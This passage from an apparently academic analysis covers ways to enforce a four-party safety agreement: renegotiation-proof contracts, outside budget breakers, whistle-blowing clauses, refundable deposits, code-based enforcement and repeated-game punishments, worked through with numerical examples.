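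If the seller has invested, the buyer will accept the good at 19 because it is worth 20 to him, and renegotiating could not make them both better off. If she has not invested, he would refuse to pay 19, so they renegotiate before the delivery date and agree on a price of 5. Investing therefore raises her price by 14, twice what it costs her.

Buzard and Watson prove a more general version of this result for relationships in which one party takes the action that completes the trade, such as delivering or installing the good. A contract can generally achieve efficient investment and trade if the other party makes the investment, even when the investment is cooperative, but generally not if the same party does both. The result assumes that the investment brings no direct gain if the parties trade as little as possible.

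They reach a different conclusion from much of the earlier literature because they model the trade differently. Maskin and Moore, Hausch and Che, and Segal and Whinston (2002) treat the trade as something the enforcer carries out. Watson's earlier work, on which this analysis builds, shows that this amounts to considering only "forcing" contracts. Once the parties have sent their reports, a forcing contract makes the trading party take the same action whatever has happened. The contract with a price of 19 is non-forcing, because the buyer's choice depends on whether the seller invested.

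Serrano (2004), in *On Watson's Non-Forcing Contracts and Renegotiation*, objects that when non-forcing contracts go beyond Maskin and Moore's limits, they also create undesirable equilibria. These contracts are more convincing if the parties only need the good outcome to be possible than if they need to exclude every bad one.

A safety agreement could use this idea if someone else must later make a one-off decision about the contributions. Suppose one party builds monitoring equipment and another has a single chance to accept it before a system goes into operation. A court may be unable to assess the equipment's quality but able to verify whether the second party accepted it. Payment on acceptance could then reward quality. The idea would not help with a cash contribution to a continuing programme, because nobody makes a final decision and the parties can always bargain again.

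### Penalties drawn by lot

Maskin and Moore solve the seller's problem with a lottery that, like Rasmusen's, punishes parties that dislike risk. The seller first states whether she invested. If she says no, she and the buyer trade at 10. If she says yes, the buyer can accept a price of 20 or challenge her. After a challenge, he pays her an amount set by a lottery, and the two then bargain over the good as before.

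Suppose the lottery is as bad for the buyer as a certain payment of 12.5, but the seller values it at less than 5 because the amount is so uncertain. If the seller has invested, the buyer gets 20 − 20 = 0 by accepting and 10 − 12.5 = −2.5 by challenging, so he accepts. If she has not, he gets 10 − 20 = −10 by accepting and 5 − 12.5 = −7.5 by challenging, so he challenges. She then gets less than 5 + 5 = 10, the amount she would have received by telling the truth. She will therefore claim to have invested only if she has. Investing raises her price from 10 to 20, so it is worth the 7 it costs.

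The lottery has to take place instantly, because given time, the buyer and seller would replace it with a fixed payment that both preferred. In a footnote, Maskin and Moore say they disagree with each other about whether such a lottery could work in practice.

Rasmusen's "massacre" contract, in which three parties chosen at random each pay 20 to the fourth, depends on timing in a similar way. Suppose each party dislikes this lottery as much as a sure loss of 7, which is enough to deter default if the draw takes place. But before the draw, all four parties would gain by cancelling it, just as they would with a group penalty of 7. After the draw, the winner will block any change because it would lose the 60 it is owed.

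Rasmusen recognises this difficulty and suggests two ways to stop the parties from cancelling the draw. One is to allocate the punishments automatically, as soon as low output appears. He mentions stock-market results in the *Wall Street Journal* as a possible source of random numbers, which somebody proposed using to allocate bids during the "Electric Conspiracy", a bid-rigging case. The other is to hold the draw after the members have made their efforts but before anyone sees the output. Rasmusen argues that anyone who objects to the draw at that point must have shirked, because a team that has worked properly has nothing to fear from it.

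Andolfatto and Nosal (1997), in *Optimal Team Contracts*, reply that his argument depends on "rather extreme conditions" about which individual actions in a renegotiation attempt are verifiable. They find that without those conditions, efficient budget-balanced contracts are not feasible, as Holmström had argued. This objection is serious for a safety agreement because the four parties can privately discuss cancelling the lottery, and an enforcer that can't prove who failed to contribute probably can't prove who started that discussion.

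The draw would also have to happen within a narrow period. If it took place before the contributions were due, the party that stood to receive 60 would want a shortfall and could cause one by defaulting. If it took place after a long audit, the parties would have time to cancel it. An automatic draw on the due date would best limit both problems. Even then, an innocent party could lose 20 through a counting error. Rasmusen accepts that if output were sometimes low despite high effort, the massacre would cause larger accidental punishments than a scapegoat contract and might no longer be the better choice.

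### Making renegotiation unprofitable

A more recent proposal leaves the parties free to renegotiate but makes it costly to try. It concerns a principal who hires an agent, cannot see how hard the agent works, and encourages effort by paying more when the results are good. *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) shows that if the two can renegotiate after the agent has worked but before the results arrive, the principal cannot obtain high effort with certainty. The agent dislikes risk, so at that point both gain by replacing the variable pay with a safe wage. An agent who was sure of getting that wage would not work hard, so in equilibrium the agent chooses effort at random.

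Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025), in *Mediated Renegotiation*, illustrate the problem with a numerical example. The agent's satisfaction from a wage is the square root of the wage. Hard work lowers that satisfaction by 2 and produces a good result with probability 3/4, compared with 1/4 for little work. The agent will take the job only if satisfaction is at least 10.

The best contract pays the agent 169 for a good result and 81 for a bad one. If the agent works hard, its average satisfaction is ¾ × 13 + ¼ × 9 − 2 = 10, and the principal pays 147 on average. Once the agent has worked hard, a fixed wage of 144 would give it the same satisfaction and save the principal 3 on average. But an agent who expected this offer would do little work and get a satisfaction of 12 instead of 10.

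Attar and colleagues add a mediator, which can be a person or a computer program, with whom the agent can communicate privately:

1. The principal offers new terms.
2. Before replying, the agent can report the offer to the mediator.
3. After a report, the mediator tosses a coin and tells only the agent the result. One side raises the pay in the original contract to 225 and 121, which gives the agent 12. The other lowers it to 121 and 49, which gives the agent 8.
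4. The agent accepts the principal's offer or keeps the original contract as the coin has changed it.

The coin toss is worth 10 on average, the same as the unchanged contract, so the agent gains nothing by reporting an offer that the principal never made. When there is an offer, the agent can accept it after an unlucky toss and reject it after a lucky one. The principal then has to pay 199 on average whenever the agent rejects. The results for the principal, if the agent has worked hard, are:

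| Principal's offer of a fixed wage | Agent's response | Principal's average payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | Keeps the original contract | 147 |
| Just above 100 | Accepts only after an unlucky toss | About 149.5 |
| 144 | Accepts only after an unlucky toss | 171.5 |
| Just above 196 | Always accepts | About 196 |

The principal does best by making no offer, so the original contract survives and the agent works hard. The coin is tossed only if the principal tries to renegotiate. Because the agent is indifferent between hard work and little work under this contract, Attar and colleagues also construct a slightly altered version that makes hard work the only equilibrium.

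The communication has to be private, because a principal who knew the result of the toss could adapt the offer to it. To guarantee the agent time to report, Attar and colleagues suggest relying on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a person's ability to seek advice before signing new terms. They also show how to replace the mediator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a public blockchain. The program tosses the coin in public, but the agent has already submitted a coded message that determines which side is lucky. Nobody else can read the message until the agent reveals the key.

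A program of this kind does not prevent every form of renegotiation. If it pays out of ordinary accounts, the parties can agree to empty them. They could lock up enough money in advance to cover every possible payment, but Attar and colleagues expect this to be too expensive in most cases.

Their result does not yet offer a solution for the four-party agreement. They discuss extensions to other settings, including procurement and insurance, but none in which members of a group share a cost and bargain with one another. In their main model, only the principal makes offers, and the principal bears the cost when the agent rejects one. In a group, any party, whether a contributor or the defaulter, could propose cancelling the penalty. Several parties might have to report the proposal, and the others could pay them in a side contract not to.

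Renegotiation would also save more in the group case. In the one-agent example, it would save the principal 3, and a coin toss that changes the agent's satisfaction by 2 is enough to prevent it. With a group penalty of 12 each, the four parties could save 48 in total by reaching an agreement, yet talks have to fail at least half the time to deter default. A private lottery might create enough disagreement to prevent a deal, but it would probably have to be much larger than the coin toss, and the parties would have to be able to afford its payments.

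## Theory: outside collectors, deposits and bonds

A group penalty fails under renegotiation because all four parties gain by keeping the money. If they owe it to an outsider, called a budget breaker, cancelling the penalty creates no overall gain. Suppose each party must pay the budget breaker 7 after a shortfall. Cancelling the penalty would save the parties 28 and cost the budget breaker 28, so no price for cancelling it would leave all five better off. The penalty therefore stands, and a lone defaulter ends with 5 instead of 6, even though nobody can prove who defaulted.

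This works only if the parties cannot take away the outsider's right to the money without its consent. The legal analysis below considers whether the law gives it such a right. The outsider must also insist on most of what the parties owe it. If it settles for less than 24 in total, each party's quarter is less than 6, and a party again gains by defaulting.

### The outsider's interest in a default

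Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, object that the outsider faces a temptation of its own, which could make the arrangement not credible. They offer this as a reason budget-breaking schemes are less common than active monitoring, even though they would save the cost of supervision.

In the example, the outsider receives 28 if somebody defaults and nothing if everybody contributes. Defaulting leaves a party only 1 worse off than contributing, so any bribe above 1 is enough to make it default. If the outsider bribes party 1 with 2, party 1 ends with 7 instead of 6 and the outsider keeps 26. The three contributors end with −5 each.

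A heavier penalty makes the problem worse. If each party owes P after a shortfall, party 1 will default for a bribe of just over P − 6, while the outsider collects 4P. Together, the two gain 27 by arranging a default when the penalty is 7, and 66 when it is 20.

The outsider and party 1 might not trust each other to go through with this. But they can sign a side contract under which the outsider pays the bribe if only three contributions arrive. The number of contributions is verifiable, so a court that could enforce the main agreement could enforce the side contract too.

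Baliga and Sjöström prove that an outsider does not help when payments depend only on the total. In the four-party example, parties 2, 3 and 4 must each receive at least 6 more from the agreement when four contributions arrive than when three do. The outsider and party 1 together must also receive at least 6 more, or they would gain by arranging a default. These differences add up to at least 24, but they must sum to zero because payments among the five sum to zero in both cases. Holmström found the same contradiction, and here the outsider counts as part of the team.

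### A clause that rewards whistle-blowing

The way out that Baliga and Sjöström propose is for the enforcer to ask the outsider, in private, whether it has made a side contract and with whom. Their model has a team of two, but they say that the results also apply to bigger teams. A version for the four-party example, with invented amounts, might be:

| What the enforcer learns | Payments |
|---|---|
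| All four contributions arrived | None |
| Contributions are short and the outsider names nobody | Each party pays the outsider 7 |
| Contributions are short and the outsider names a party | The named party pays 42, of which 30 goes to the outsider and 4 to each of the other three |

Bribery then fails for the following reasons:

1. The outsider offers party 1 a bribe of 5 to default. The side contract makes the bribe payable if contributions are short.
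2. If party 1 accepts and defaults, the outsider owes it 5 whatever it tells the enforcer.
3. The outsider collects 28 by keeping quiet and 30 by naming party 1, so it names party 1.
4. Party 1 ends with 12 − 42 + 5 = −25. Foreseeing this, it refuses the bribe.

A bigger bribe does not help. Party 1 would need more than 36 to come out ahead, and the outsider collects only 30.

The obvious countermeasure is a term in the side contract that penalises the outsider for naming party 1, but the contract's enforcer would need to know what the outsider reported. Party 1 knows that it paid 42 instead of 7, but it cannot prove this because the main proceedings were private. The enforcer could question party 1 and the outsider, but their answers would be no more reliable than the parties' votes on who defaulted, because by then each wants more money regardless of what happened.

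The colluders might still tell the truth if each expected the other to, and Baliga and Sjöström let a side contract encourage this by threatening to destroy money if the two accounts disagree. But there is always another equilibrium in which the answers reveal nothing, and a party that expects it will refuse the bribe. The main agreement therefore has an equilibrium without bribery, but it may have others. To remove them, Baliga and Sjöström add a preliminary round. In their buyer–seller model, each side announces a whole number, and announcing the higher number wins a payment and replaces the contract with a simpler one. Governments and companies seem very unlikely to agree to this.

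An outsider can also help with the hold-up problem. In the earlier example, the seller's investment cost her 7, but the best contract between her and the buyer gave her only 5 more for investing. Suppose both now report whether she invested. If they agree that she did not, she pays the buyer 3. If they disagree, each pays the outsider 20. The buyer no longer gains by denying a real investment, and the two cannot cancel the fines without the outsider. Investing is now worth 5 + 3 = 8 to the seller, which covers her cost.

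Baliga and Sjöström's contract orders "no trade" whatever the buyer and seller report, and leaves them to renegotiate and trade afterwards. If the order depended on the reports, anyone who saw it could work out what the buyer had reported. The outsider could then bribe the buyer to lie and use the order to confirm that he had.

### When side contracts have better evidence

These results rest on what Baliga and Sjöström call the symmetry assumption, which is that groups of every size have access to the same contracting technology. The main contract and the side contract each have an honest enforcer, and neither enforcer can see the other's proceedings. Baliga and Sjöström regard this as a fair middle position between assuming side contracts are impossible and assuming they work perfectly. If side contracts are illegal and therefore harder to enforce, the main agreement is even safer.

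The colluders may, however, have better evidence than the assumption allows. Suppose party 1 can get a receipt showing that it paid 42. The side contract can then require the outsider to pay party 1 a further 50 if party 1 produces that receipt. The outsider would get 30 − 50 − 5 = −25 by naming party 1 and 28 − 5 = 23 by keeping quiet. It therefore keeps quiet and again fails to stop party 1 from defaulting.

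Baliga and Sjöström rule out such evidence by assuming that the enforcer gives no receipts. They suggest that a computer program could open a new bank account for each payment. This may be possible in private arbitration, but a listed company or a government could hardly make a large payment without leaving a record. Some colluders may not need a contract, because they deal with each other regularly and can rely on trust.

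The size of the fines is another obstacle. The named party must pay more than 28, since otherwise the outsider would prefer to keep quiet. The clause therefore cannot work if the enforcer can take at most 7 from any party. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that limited wealth and limited liability would make their result harder to achieve.

A simpler precaution is to choose an outsider that the default would hurt. In the example, the outsider and party 1 together gain 27 by arranging a default, so an outsider that would lose more than 27 from a missing contribution has no reason to offer a bribe. A public body responsible for the people at risk might qualify, if it cared enough about the harm.

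### A deposit paid in advance

With a deposit, the parties pay first and get their money back if they contribute. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a two-stage scheme. Each party first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all of them pay, they then decide whether to contribute, and any party that defaults loses its deposit. If any party does not pay, the institution returns all the deposits and the parties are free to contribute or not.

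The deposit must exceed what a party gains by defaulting, which is 6 in the four-party example. If the other three parties pay the deposit, the fourth gains by paying too, because it ends with 6 instead of 0. If any of the others refuses, the fourth loses nothing by paying. But if two or more parties refuse, none of them can make the scheme work by paying alone, so nobody paying is also an equilibrium.

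Gerber and Wichardt argue that a deposit scheme needs a much weaker institution than a system of fines does. Nobody has to collect money from an unwilling defaulter, and the institution "only has to resist demands to repay forfeited deposits". The scheme can also require each party to prove that it has contributed. This helps when the enforcer cannot otherwise identify the defaulter, although an honest party with poor records might lose its deposit.

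Under this scheme, a party that contributes 10 and deposits 6 needs 16 in ready money, even though it gets the deposit back. Gerber and Wichardt suggest reducing this amount by building up the public good in steps and returning the deposits after each one. In the example, a party could contribute 5 and deposit 3, get the 3 back, and use it as the deposit for a second contribution of 5. It would then need 13 instead of 16. In the published version of the paper, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009), each player gets its deposit back immediately when it contributes its share.

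If the contribution is a cash payment, a deposit may be unnecessary, because each party can pay its 10 into an account that funds the programme if all four pay and refunds the money otherwise. Deposits are more useful for contributions that a party cannot hand over in advance, such as inspections, safety research or lower emissions.

Under all these arrangements, a party will refuse to pay in if it expects the other three to go ahead without it. The same weakness arose over signing.

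Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) propose deposits for a climate treaty in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime*. They were responding to the weak enforcement of the Kyoto Protocol, whose penalties were not legally binding and which provided no further punishment for a country that refused its penalty. Under their scheme, each country deposits a significant sum when it ratifies the treaty and adds to it every year until the commitment period begins and the emissions limits apply.

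According to *Effective climate agreement not likely* (2014), an article about this research, an international secretariat would hold the deposits, and each country's total deposit would equal the expected cost of cutting its emissions. Countries that met their targets would get everything back with interest, and the others would lose some or all of their deposits. These deposits are larger than the theory requires, at 10 instead of just over 6 in the four-party example. According to the article, Hovi himself sees little chance that governments will adopt such a scheme, because strict enforcement is not politically feasible.

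### Deposits paid in instalments

Safety programmes often need contributions every year, and an agreement with a known final year has an additional weakness. In that year the parties have no future cooperation to protect, so they all default. Because they expect this, they have no reason to contribute in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year.

*Refundable Deposits* offers a solution in which the parties pay a neutral intermediary as they go along:

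1. In each period, the parties decide whether to contribute, and everyone sees what the others have done.
2. Each party then decides whether to pay a deposit for that period.
3. After the last period, the intermediary returns the deposits according to a rule that it announced before the first.

The first party to miss either a contribution or a deposit gets nothing back. The others get refunds, but everyone stops contributing for the remaining periods. The intermediary must be able to see who has contributed, keep the money safe and follow its own rule. The deposits are voluntary, but the amounts are set so that each party prefers to pay.

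The scheme must also be able to pay for itself. Its feasibility condition is that, whatever happens,

refund to party i ≤ total deposits that party i has paid.

The intermediary therefore never needs outside money, and no party's refund comes out of another's deposits.

*Refundable Deposits* gives the example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0 if both default, r if both cooperate, and 1 if it defaults alone. However long the game lasts, the final refund must be at least 1 − r, the gain from defaulting in the last period. In most of the standard versions of the game that the paper considers, the players can build up this amount in two or three periods.

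In the four-party example, the corresponding amounts are 0, 6 and 12, so the refund must be at least 6. Suppose the agreement lasts three years and each party values money received a year later at 10 per cent less. The cheapest schedule of deposits is then:

| Year | Deposit after contributing | Value of keeping the agreement from that year on | Value of defaulting that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 15.6 | 12 |
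| 2 | 4.8 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

In the third year, for example, a contributing party gets 6 plus its refund of 6. A party is indifferent in the last two years, so a practical scheme would ask for slightly more.

Paying in instalments is cheaper than paying everything at the start, because the intermediary holds the money for less time. The schedule costs each party 0.66 in lost value, compared with 1.14 for a deposit of 6 at the beginning of the first year. But a party has little money at stake early on, so *Refundable Deposits* recommends earlier deposits when the main danger is that parties will withdraw.

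The low cost also depends on a threat that the parties may want to cancel. A party that defaults in the first year loses no deposit, because it has not paid one yet. It contributes only because a default would end all cooperation. But after a default, the other three would each get 2 a year by carrying on instead of 0 by stopping, and the defaulter would gladly accept 12 a year. If everyone expects the three to continue, a deposit must offset three years of free-riding. By the same calculation, each party would then have to pay about 20 at the start instead of 6.

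*Refundable Deposits* finds a similar pattern in an example with eight players and ten periods, where the more players continue to contribute after a default, the larger the refund must be. The paper presents this as the tradeoff for a milder punishment, which the other players can sustain with deposits of their own. The milder punishment is probably also more realistic for parties that can renegotiate.

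### Who keeps a forfeited deposit

*Refundable Deposits* allows a forfeited deposit to go either to the other players or to the intermediary. The choice makes no difference in the paper's model, where the intermediary has no interests of its own, but it could matter a great deal in practice. The following table assumes a single round, deposits of 7, and a defaulter whom the deposit holder can identify.

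| Who receives the forfeited 7 | Who gains by arranging a default in advance | Who gains from a refund after a default |
|---|---|---|
| The holder | The holder and the defaulter | The depositors, at the holder's expense |
| Nobody | Nobody | The depositors |
| The other three parties, equally | Nobody | Only the defaulter |

If the holder keeps the money, Eswaran and Kotwal's objection applies again. The holder gains 7 from a default that costs the defaulter only 1, so it can afford to bribe a party to default. Paying the holder a fixed fee would be safer. *Refundable Deposits* shows that the parties can fund this fee by depositing slightly more than they will get back.

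If nobody receives the money, the deposit's effect depends on who can order an early refund. If the holder must obey a joint instruction from all four depositors, default is profitable, just as it was with a fine of 7 that nobody received, because the four can share the money they save. If the holder can decide by itself, the parties will put pressure on it instead. A secretariat that depends on the same parties for its budget might find this hard to resist. McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, makes the general point that a penalty must be credible, meaning that someone will actually impose it, as well as large enough to deter.

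Sharing the forfeited deposit equally among the other three parties avoids both problems, as it did with fines, but only if the holder can tell who defaulted. If the holder knows only that a contribution is missing, it must keep all four deposits or send them outside the group, and the outside recipient again has a reason to offer bribes.

*Refundable Deposits* suggests that countries could pledge government bonds instead of cash. A bond can keep earning interest while the intermediary holds it, which makes the pledge cheaper. But a government's own bonds are weaker security than cash or another country's bonds, because a government that breaks the safety agreement might also refuse to pay on its bonds.

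### Enforcement by code

A computer program could hold the deposits and apply the refund rule without any discretion. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system of this kind for AI agents, which are programs that act on behalf of people or companies. The agent works inside a secure program called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

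In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent can spend up to €2,000, and the Airlock holds a separate payment of €300 for the agency. It releases this payment when the agent proves that the bookings are confirmed and the visa has arrived, without asking the family for approval. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

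The two sides have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and its descriptions of what each action does in the world, but not each other or the agent. Both can check which software is running before they sign. Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish their system from a smart contract because the Airlock can also control bookings and documents, while a smart contract governs only what happens on a blockchain.

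A similar program could hold the four parties' deposits, return each one on proof of a contribution, and divide any that remained on the due date among the parties that had contributed. This goes beyond what Ciliberto and colleagues have shown, since their system is for one agent under one contract. They mention deposits as a possible way to allocate losses, but leave the design for later work. They also note that an automatic remedy needs a trigger that a program can evaluate. If the available records do not show a failure, the parties must find more evidence or accept the risk. A program therefore cannot enforce a penalty for a default that the parties can see but not prove.

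A second contract might also undo the first. In a footnote, Baliga and Sjöström consider a new contract that all the parties sign, including the outsider, and that declares the old one invalid. They say it is not clear which contract a court would enforce. If a program holds the deposits, whether the parties can undo the agreement depends partly on the program's design. If it releases the deposits whenever all the parties consent, they can renegotiate as easily as before. If it has no such function, they cannot recover the money, but they also cannot adapt the agreement when costs change.

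Even a program that nobody can alter depends on the information it receives. Suppose it destroys 7 from each of four parties' deposits unless it receives confirmation that all four contributed. After a default, the parties could save 28, without changing the contract, by jointly confirming a contribution that never arrived. To prevent this, the confirmation would have to come from someone who does not share in the saving and will not take a bribe.

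Colluders could use the same technology. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can support harmful coordination as well as useful agreements. Their Airlock also keeps a log of the actions it accepts, which both parties can read. But the whistle-blowing clause works only if the outsider and its partner cannot prove to another enforcer what the outsider reported. If the log recorded that report, a second program could read it and punish the outsider for telling the truth.

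## Theory: agreements without a court

Often no court can collect a penalty from a state, and states may not trust anyone to hold a deposit. They can still respond to a default by withholding their own future contributions. This threat matters only if the four parties expect to face the same choice every year, with no known final year. Otherwise they would need something like a deposit in place of this threat.

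The strength of the threat depends on how much the parties care about later years. Their discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving 1 next year, so if δ is 0.9, they treat a gain of 10 next year as worth 9 now.

The simplest threat is that a single default will end all contributions forever. A party that always contributes gets 6 a year, worth 6/(1 − δ) altogether, while a party that defaults gets 12 once and 0 afterwards, so the threat is large enough to deter default if δ is at least 0.5. But after a default, all four parties would rather start contributing again, and Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

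### Weak renegotiation-proofness

Farrell and Maskin propose a test for threats of this kind. An agreement without a court is a plan that specifies what each party should do after every possible history. The plan is subgame-perfect if no party could ever gain by departing from it alone. A continuation is the part of the plan that remains after a particular history.

Let Uᵢ(σ) be the value to party i of a continuation σ. A subgame-perfect plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if it has no two continuations, σ¹ and σ², such that

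Uᵢ(σ¹) > Uᵢ(σ²) for every party i.

If a plan had two possible continuations, σ¹ and σ², and every party did better under σ¹, the parties would all agree to switch to σ¹ whenever the plan called for σ². The threat to end all contributions is not renegotiation-proof because every party gets 6/(1 − δ) if cooperation continues and 0 if it ends.

The test is weak because it compares a plan's continuations only with each other. A plan under which everybody always defaults passes, because it contains no better continuation to switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore add a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for everyone than some other weakly renegotiation-proof plan. They prefer this version, but in some games no plan satisfies it.

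For two patient parties, they reduce the weak test to two requirements. The punishment must keep the defaulter below its normal payoff even if the defaulter makes its best response, and it must leave the other party at least as well off as usual. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof that such punishments are sufficient and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. The correction doesn't change the practical lesson that somebody has to prefer the punishment to forgiveness.

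### A punishment that some parties want to keep

Suppose party 1 defaults. The next year, it must contribute while some of the others withhold. After that, all four contribute again. The table gives the results for the punishment year.

| Response to party 1's default | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes (forgiveness) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
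| Parties 2, 3 and 4 withhold | −6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Only parties 3 and 4 withhold | −2 | −2 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

If the other three parties all withhold, each gets 4 instead of 6, so everyone prefers forgiveness. If only parties 3 and 4 withhold, they get 8 each, so they will refuse to forgive. Party 2 would like to forgive, but the terms change only if all four agree.

Party 1 gains 6 by defaulting and loses 8 the following year, so it is deterred if 8δ ≥ 6, or δ ≥ 0.75. The same condition makes it contribute during its punishment, because refusing would save it 6 again and bring another year of punishment. The condition also keeps party 2 contributing, provided that party 2 would be punished next for stopping. A default leaves parties 3 and 4 worse off, since each loses 4 in the year it happens and gains only 2 in the next.

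Renegotiation thus raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.75. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, the agreement works if the parties notice a default and respond within a year. If each round lasts three years, the discount factor between rounds is 0.9³, or about 0.73, which is slightly too low.

Punishment works when two parties withhold. Each then saves 10 and loses 8 in benefits, whereas if three withhold, each saves 10 and loses 12. Punishment by all the other parties is therefore credible only in groups of up to three. If only one party withholds, the defaulter loses just 4 after gaining 6, which is too little to deter default. Punishment by two works in any group larger than two because none of these amounts depends on how many other parties are contributing.

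Farrell and Maskin say that their results extend to larger groups, but they doubt that their concepts are appropriate there, because some of the parties could renegotiate without the rest. This is a serious problem for the four-party agreement if the defaulter can pay the punishers. Parties 3 and 4 need only slightly more than 2 each to give up the punishment. Party 1 could pay them both and end with almost 2, so it would lose little more than 4 in the second year, and defaulting would again be profitable. If all four parties instead shared the 12 saved by forgiveness equally, party 1 would end with 1 and lose 5, which is still not enough to deter it, whatever its discount factor.

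The punishers could prevent this by demanding more. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would have to take about 6.7 of the 8 that party 1 gains from forgiveness. The punishment is more secure if the parties have no easy way to pay each other.

### How many parties a treaty can include

Barrett (1999), in *A Theory of Full International Cooperation*, proves a conjecture by Olson that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation through a self-enforcing agreement. His game is a linear prisoner's dilemma with many players, like the four-party example. What counts as small varies by problem, from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

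The example helps to explain this range. If a contribution costs c and gives each party b, punishment by all the others is credible only if the number of parties, n, satisfies

n ≤ 1 + c/b.

With a cost of 10 and a benefit of 4, the limit is 3.5, so three parties can cooperate but four cannot. If the benefit is 6, the limit falls to about 2.7, so three parties cannot cooperate. If the benefit is 0.0502, the limit is just over 200.

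But with 200 parties, each would then gain only 200 × 0.0502 − 10 = 0.04 from full cooperation. More generally, when n is within the limit, a party's gain from full cooperation, nb − c, is at most b. Under this kind of punishment, a large agreement can survive only when each member gains little from it.

One answer is to divide the parties into smaller groups. In *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control*, Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) use weak renegotiation-proofness to compare one global treaty with two regional ones, and find that the two treaties can include more countries. Suppose six parties in the example form two agreements of three. If one party defaults, its two regional partners withhold for a year while the other region continues as usual. Each partner gets 16 instead of its normal 14, so it will carry out the punishment. A single agreement in which everybody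 punishes could include only three of the six.

In *A climate agreement with full participation*, Froyn and Hovi (2008) limit the number of countries that punish a defaulter within a single agreement. This removes the upper limit on membership, so the regional division is unnecessary. The punishment by parties 3 and 4 is based on the same principle. In Froyn and Hovi's model, countries can only cooperate or default. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) shows that an agreement can also be efficient when countries can choose any level of emissions, if the discount factor is high enough. The parties then do not have to accept smaller commitments in order to include more members.

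The required discount factor can depend on small details. In the example, lowering the benefit of each contribution from 4 to 3.5 raises the gain from default to 6.5 and reduces the loss from a punishment by two parties to 7, so the discount factor would have to be at least 0.93. If the benefit fell to 3.3, three parties could credibly withhold, and a discount factor of 0.68 would be enough. A real agreement would need a wide margin because its members could not measure costs and benefits this precisely.

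### Moving contributions to the defaulter

Withholding contributions leaves everyone with less protection. Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, avoid this by keeping the total contribution constant and giving the defaulter a larger share of it. Their rule, called Linear Compensation, is

new contribution = target + (own shortfall − average shortfall) × α.

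A party's shortfall is how far its last contribution fell below the required amount, and α is a number the parties fix in advance. If everybody pays, all contributions return to their targets.

To apply the rule to the four-party example, suppose that parties can contribute any amount, that every 10 contributed still gives each party 4, and that spending more than 40 in total brings no further benefit. Each party's target is 10, and α is 1.2. If party 1 pays nothing and the others pay in full, party 1's shortfall is 10 and the average shortfall is 2.5. The next year party 1 owes 10 + 7.5 × 1.2 = 19, while the others owe 7 each, so the total is again 40. If everybody pays, party 1's net payoff that year is −3 and each of the others gets 9.

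Party 1 gains 6 by defaulting and loses 9 the following year, so a discount factor of 0.67 is enough to deter it. It cannot persuade the others to forgive the default, because each would lose 3. It also cannot gain by paying them to forgive it, because forgiveness would save the group nothing. A fine paid to the other parties would resist renegotiation for the same reasons, but this penalty does not need a court to collect it.

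Heitzig and colleagues prove that the rule is strongly renegotiation-proof and that no group of players can gain by departing from it, even over many rounds. If all players benefit equally, α need be no larger than 1/δ. The proof rests on several assumptions:

1. The parties expect to continue indefinitely and see one another's contributions after each round.
2. They know which total is best for the group and have agreed on each party's target.
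3. They share costs so that an additional unit is equally expensive for everyone, as in an efficient market for emissions permits.
4. They discount the future in the same way.
5. In principle, a party's contribution can be any amount, including a negative one.

The third assumption suits cash payments better than work that only one party can do. For example, if a laboratory fails to test its own system, the group cannot restore the missing protection by asking it for more money next year.

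The last assumption matters if a party keeps defaulting. If party 1 never pays, the others' required contributions fall from 7 to 4.3, then to about 1.9, and then below zero. In a climate agreement, a negative contribution means a country emits more than it would have without the agreement. In a safety programme, it would mean taking money out or creating extra risk.

Heitzig and colleagues also consider a version in which contributions cannot fall below a set minimum. If that minimum is zero, party 1 could eventually owe the full 40. Paying it would leave party 1 with −24 for one year, after which it would again get 6 a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, those later gains are worth 54 today, so paying is better than staying out forever. Still, a government that refused to pay 10 seems unlikely to agree to pay 40.

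The costs, the limits and the discount factor determine whether this limited version deters default. Heitzig and colleagues tested it in a climate model with 12 world regions. Under one division of the targets, none of the 4,095 possible groups of regions could gain by defaulting. A division that gave everyone in the world the same gain failed with similar limits, because some groups of industrialised regions could profit from free-riding. Both divisions failed when the regions shared costs through market prices.

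The rule has two practical advantages over harsher punishments. It responds to small mistakes with small adjustments, and it lets the parties revise their targets while still counting past shortfalls. Heitzig and colleagues contrast it with the Kyoto Protocol, which added 1.3 times a country's shortfall to its next target without reducing anyone else's. In their model, this would raise the total of the targets above the best level and give all the parties a reason to renegotiate.

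### Group punishments run by insiders

All these punishments require the parties to know who defaulted. When they can see only the total, they may want a group penalty, which Holmström thought an outsider should administer. In *Group Punishments without Commitment*, Tengelsen, Zetlin-Jones and Bisetti (2017) find that the members of a team can enforce such penalties themselves if they are patient enough, and that the team is better off as a result. In their model, the team works together repeatedly. After each result, a planner who wants the best for the team can punish it by taking money out, but cannot promise in advance to do so.

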